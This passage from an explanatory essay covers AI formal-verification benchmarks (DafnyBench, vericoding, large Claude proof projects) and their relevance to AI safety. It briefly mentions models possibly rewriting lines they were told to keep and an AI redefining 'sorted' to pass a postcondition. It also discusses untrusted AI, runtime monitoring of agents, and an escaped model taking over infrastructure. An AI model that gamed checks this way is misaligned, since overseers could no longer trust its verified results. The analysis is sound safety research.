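Loughridge and colleagues warn that the models may have seen some of the answers in training, because the GitHub programs were public, complete with their hints, and language models learn from large amounts of public code. A model that remembers a proof gets the same score as one that works it out. The team lists the repositories so that developers can exclude them from training, but this doesn't help with models already trained on them. *Toward Automated Contamination free Dafny Benchmark Generation*, a workshop talk from January 2026, raises the same concern about Dafny benchmarks in general. It proposes generating new verified programs from descriptions of programming problems, and the first 200 problems yielded 76 such programs.

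Every DafnyBench program also fits in a single file. Real software usually consists of many files and relies on libraries, so a proof about one part can depend on what other parts guarantee. Loughridge and colleagues suggest adding such programs to the benchmark.

DafnyBench's most important omission is that it does not test whether models can write specifications, which Loughridge and colleagues call "a demanding and crucial skill". They point to Clover as the most sophisticated attempt to test this. Clover starts with a program's code, its specification and a description in English, and checks whether each agrees with the other two. Dafny checks the code against the specification. For the other checks, GPT-4 tries to reconstruct one of the three from another, and Clover compares the result with the original. For example, GPT-4 writes new code from the specification alone, and Clover runs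 the new and original code on five inputs. If the specification is too weak, the new code is likely to behave differently.

With up to ten tries at each check, Clover accepted 52 of 60 correct programs and none of the 240 versions that Sun and colleagues had deliberately made inconsistent. But the programs were small, and GPT-4 often overlooked missing information when comparing two English descriptions. The method would also be hard to apply to all of DafnyBench, because some of the GitHub programs have no adequate description to compare with the code.

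Loughridge and colleagues propose a simpler test, which they had not yet tried. It would use example right and wrong answers for each problem, and score a specification by how many right answers it allows and how many wrong ones it rejects. For the binary search, a wrong answer might be −2 when looking for 3 in the array 1, 3, 5. The specification in the paper allows this answer, so the test would expose the gap. However, someone still has to choose the examples, and the examples have to cover everything the English description means.

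## What verification scores show about AI safety

Loughridge and colleagues expected AI to make formal verification far cheaper and eventually almost free. Models have since become much better at it. Whether this improvement makes AI safer depends on what people can write into a specification, and on whether proofs about programs help with AI systems that nobody can specify.

### From 68% to 96%

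In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk from November 2025, Tegmark said that AI's success rate at verifying finished programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Both figures appear in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), a paper Tegmark co-wrote that reran DafnyBench with its original prompts.

Claude 3 Opus scored 68% on its own, whereas 96% is the share of programs that at least one of several models solved. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 89.2%. Excluding the roughly 27% of programs that verify without any hints, Claude 3 Opus solved about 56% and Opus 4.1 about 85%, which is still a large improvement in little more than a year.

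Newer models may owe some of their scores to memory, since they have had more chances to learn the published solutions. The 70 files that do not compile also complicate the results. If models had failed on all of these, the highest possible score would have been 712 out of 782, or 91%. The combined score was higher, so models must have succeeded on at least 45 of those files, perhaps by rewriting lines they had been told to leave alone.

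Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 86.2% with *DafnyPro*'s repaired files and check against altered code. Subtracting the gains from the repairs and the tool's two other aids gives an estimated score of about 69%, roughly what Claude 3 Opus scored under the looser rules.

One aid removes invariants that Dafny cannot prove and tries again with the rest, which added 3.2 percentage points. The other gives the model eight general tips written by an expert, which added 10.0 points. One tip is to assert `a[..] == a[..a.Length]`, which states that an array equals its slice from start to end. This is obvious to a person, but some proofs fail without it. DafnyBench therefore partly measures familiarity with the verifier's quirks.

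*DafnyPro* also reports results for two small open models trained on 31,000 examples from larger models' attempts. With the tool's help and five attempts per program, the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 68% of 197 DafnyBench programs held out of its training. A model that is cheap to run can now reach about the best score of 2024. AxDafny scored 92.7% in June 2026, which leaves little room on DafnyBench for differences between the strongest systems.

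### Writing the program as well as the proof

Bursuc and colleagues also set a harder task, which they call vericoding. The model receives only a formal specification and has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets it.

They took existing collections of verified programs, including DafnyBench, and deleted the code, the proofs and any helper lemmas. They also had language models write specifications for programming exercises and for functions in NumPy, a mathematical library. They translated specifications between languages, which brought the total to 12,504 in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. About 10,900 passed the quality checks.

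A model fills marked gaps in a file, so it cannot rewrite the specification. A script checks for tricks such as `assume(false)`. If the proof fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times on most tasks.

One task is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of digits. The precondition requires every digit to be 0 or 1, and the postcondition requires the value of the result to equal the sum of the two values. The lists can be of any length, so the specification is more general than the ten-bit one for the MIPS adder. The model has to come up with the carrying rule and prove that it works. The task belongs to a set on large-number arithmetic. No single model solved more than 26% of the set in Dafny, 13% in Lean or 3% in Rust.

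Tegmark gave the overall success rates as 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These again combine the successes of several models:

| Task | Best single model | At least one model |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench (hints only) | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| Vericoding in Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Vericoding in Rust | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Vericoding in Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The last three rows are not a fair ranking of the languages. Rust programs use machine integers, which can overflow, so there is more to prove than with Dafny's unbounded integers. Verus is also newer, and some of the translated specifications were poor. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models had mostly learned to use Lean for mathematics. The models also saw the state of a Lean proof only after each attempt, while a person writing Lean sees it all the time.

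The mix of tasks also affects the scores. A quarter of the Lean tasks used a new feature for reasoning about programs, and the models together solved only 7.6% of these. Without them, the Lean rate would be about 33%. On the tasks taken from DafnyBench, the rates for Rust and Lean were nearly equal, at 35% and 34%.

Those tasks also allow a rough comparison between completing a proof and starting from nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89% of DafnyBench when given the code, but 67% of the Dafny vericoding tasks derived from DafnyBench. The second set is smaller and scored somewhat differently. Bursuc and colleagues found that models write implementations easily but struggle with the proofs. The missing lemmas therefore probably account for more of the gap than the missing code, which fits the remark by Poesia and colleagues that hints are often not the main difficulty.

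The models of 2026 are much stronger. GPT-5.4 scored 95.0% in Yao's test, which makes the 27% figure look very dated, although Yao used a different set of Lean problems and allowed many more calls to the model.

### Larger programs in 2026

Most vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, so *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* is a better test of whether AI can help with serious verification. There, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 worked under human supervision to develop proofs for 37 published algorithms, totaling more than 74,000 lines of Dafny and 2,351 lemmas.

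The hardest was the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which determines whether a network would stay connected if any two of its points were removed. Its file has 9,731 lines and first passed verification 14 days after the team recorded the specification. The researchers know of no earlier machine-checked proof of the algorithm. Many of the others took a day, though one took 123 days, including a long wait for a better proof technique.

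Before attempting a proof, the system tests each proposed invariant by running a Python copy of the program on random inputs. It can also repeat this test later. In seven cases where every other remedy had failed, the statement Claude was trying to prove turned out to be false.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a still larger project with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

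EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs all show much the same property, which is that a program exits normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own checks. The guarantee applies to 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB, in a model of a particular processor type and operating system. An image decoder that always returned a blank picture could satisfy it. Because the property is so general, nobody had to write a full specification of what each library is for.

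These projects support the forecast about cost, at least for proofs. Anthropic says that verification used to take years of expert effort and that some substantial proofs now take days. But it is still hard to get from an ordinary description of a problem to verified code. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, VCG, on 687 programming problems with Rust as the target language. Using Claude Opus 4.7, the system succeeded from beginning to end in only 7.8% of attempts. The best previously published result was 5.5%, for GPT-5.5, but the procedures differed too much for a fair comparison.

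### Why an untrusted AI could supply the proof

The argument connecting this work to AI safety comes from a 2023 paper by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher. It relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. If a checker confirms that a program meets its specification, it doesn't matter who wrote the program or why. People could therefore accept code from an AI they don't trust, even if it is far more capable than they are.

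In the 2025 talk, Tegmark compares this to finding a needle in a haystack, since anyone can recognise the needle once somebody has found it. People would write the specification, an AI would write the code and proof, and a checker of about 300 lines of Python would accept or reject them. Automatic checking matters because no person is going to read the proofs for the open-source libraries, which total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point.

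The idea of a tiny proof checker fits Lean better than Dafny. In Lean, the model has to produce a complete proof, and a small core program can check each step. Dafny's solver searches for most of the proof, so anyone who accepts the result is trusting the solver and the translation into logical formulas, both large pieces of software. That risk is probably small compared with trusting an AI, but it is greater than the risk of trusting a 300-line checker.

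Tegmark's proposal goes further than checking AI-written code. Companies would stop deploying their most powerful neural networks directly and instead use them to discover algorithms and write those algorithms out as verified software. Michaud and colleagues say the ultimate goal of MIPS, which does something like this for very small networks, is provably safe AI. The DafnyBench paper argues mainly from concerns about the reliability of ordinary software, and its results do not depend on whether the larger proposal is right.

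### Proofs of the wrong thing

An untrusted AI cannot get a false proof past a sound checker, but it can supply a valid proof of something useless. Vempaty and colleagues show that verification scores can therefore be very misleading. They reproduced an existing method in which a model writes Dafny code that a compiler turns into Python, and ran it on HumanEval, a set of 164 simple programming exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved little more than that they would finish without certain basic errors.

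The model was following the example in the prompt, which had no postcondition either, so this was not cheating. Claude might still write good postconditions when asked. The result does show that the percentage of programs a verifier accepts means very little unless one knows what the programs had to satisfy.

VCG requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but its verified programs failed hidden tests in 11.5% of cases on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications could explain this, but some failures may have had other causes, such as faulty tests or code translation errors, so the percentages are only a rough measure of bad specifications.

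Specifications written by people can also be too weak. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding solutions by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, some of which came from the original, human-written sources, and another 15% had badly translated specifications.

One practical response is to have a person approve the specification and then prevent the AI from changing it. The Dafny workflow for published algorithms does this, and also locks every definition that the specification uses. Otherwise, an AI could leave the postcondition `sorted(result)` untouched and redefine `sorted` so that every list counts as sorted. The other response is to test the specification itself. VeriContest, a recent Rust benchmark, turns each postcondition into a runnable check and tries it on right and wrong answers. Loughridge and colleagues suggested much the same test in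 2024.

Both answers require people who understand what they want well enough to recognise a bad specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right model of the system. Their employer sells verification services and so has an interest in this claim, but the VCG results also suggest it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations from plain language into formal specifications usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. Relying on a proof based on such a translation could be worse than having no proof.

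### Harm in the physical world

A careful programmer can write a good specification for a sorting program, but it is much less clear that anyone could write one for "do not harm people". *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the physical world and human harm resist exact specification. It compares proposals for guaranteed-safe AI with the models that structural engineers use to estimate how much load a bridge can bear. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI want to go well beyond such estimates by formally defining safety and proving that a system meets the definition.

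In a reply to the post, Omohundro pointed to rapid progress in automated theorem proving. Several experts expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD by 2026, and Omohundro thought this would "open the floodgates" for applications to safety. The prediction about theorem proving has come true, but the objection still applies, because a better prover can't be used to determine whether a model of the world is accurate or what should count as harm.

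Omohundro's stronger reply, made elsewhere, is to choose targets that people can define. Experts can already model a system formally and design it so that adversaries of a specified kind provably cannot break a specified rule, such as by extracting a cryptographic key, but this takes so much work that they usually attempt it only when the stakes are high. If proofs took little work to produce, experts could do this routinely.

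This is a good reason to verify much more software, but part of the objection still holds. A proof that a program never outputs a key doesn't cover an attacker who measures the chip's power use, unless the model includes power use. Omohundro wants to cover hardware leaks and even social mechanisms that are open to manipulation. Covering hardware leaks requires an accurate physical model, which is difficult but possible to improve by experiment. To cover manipulation, somebody would have to define it precisely enough for a proof, and it is hard to see how they would know when they had succeeded.

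### Verified software and general AI systems

A further objection is that even perfect verified tools would not replace work on the safety of general AI systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists formal verification among promising research areas, but says that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Proving that a program written by Claude is correct does not show how Claude itself will behave, and nobody has a specification for a good conversation.

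Tegmark proposes avoiding the problem by not deploying such networks. If a scientist discovered a new way to fly a rocket to a space station, Tegmark says, people would ask for the algorithm in code and verify it rather than put the scientist at the controls. This approach works only if useful knowledge can be turned into code. Tegmark conjectures that the proportion of knowledge that can be extracted grows with intelligence, pointing out that cats cannot write programs and people can write down a modest part of what they know.

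The evidence for this is thin. MIPS extracted programs for 32 small tasks, and methods for more realistic networks produce only approximate copies. Strong models can write many more verified programs than weak ones, but they may also gain abilities that are just as hard to write down, so the proportion they can write down need not rise. The proposal would also require companies to stop deploying general models, a policy question that verification scores cannot settle.

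Meanwhile, people use these models as agents that act on their own. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* covers studies of ways to verify what such agents plan to do. Only runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent takes them, has reached real products, and its guarantees extend one or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably make the agents complete tasks safely.

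Verification has a clearer role in the software around an AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its research agenda. It accepts that proofs cannot eliminate every risk, but argues that securing the parts people can define would leave an AI agent far fewer ways to exploit a system. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* extends this argument to outside infrastructure such as the power grid. An unusually secure grid might make it harder for a model that had escaped its developers' control to take over, so the prospect of superintelligent AI could justify precautions that would otherwise be too expensive.

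Some of this work has begun. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build verified software for running language models on shared servers. One aim is to prevent one customer's queries from affecting another's. ARIA, a British research agency, funds the project, and its call for proposals states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is Tegmark and Omohundro's argument applied to software that people can specify.
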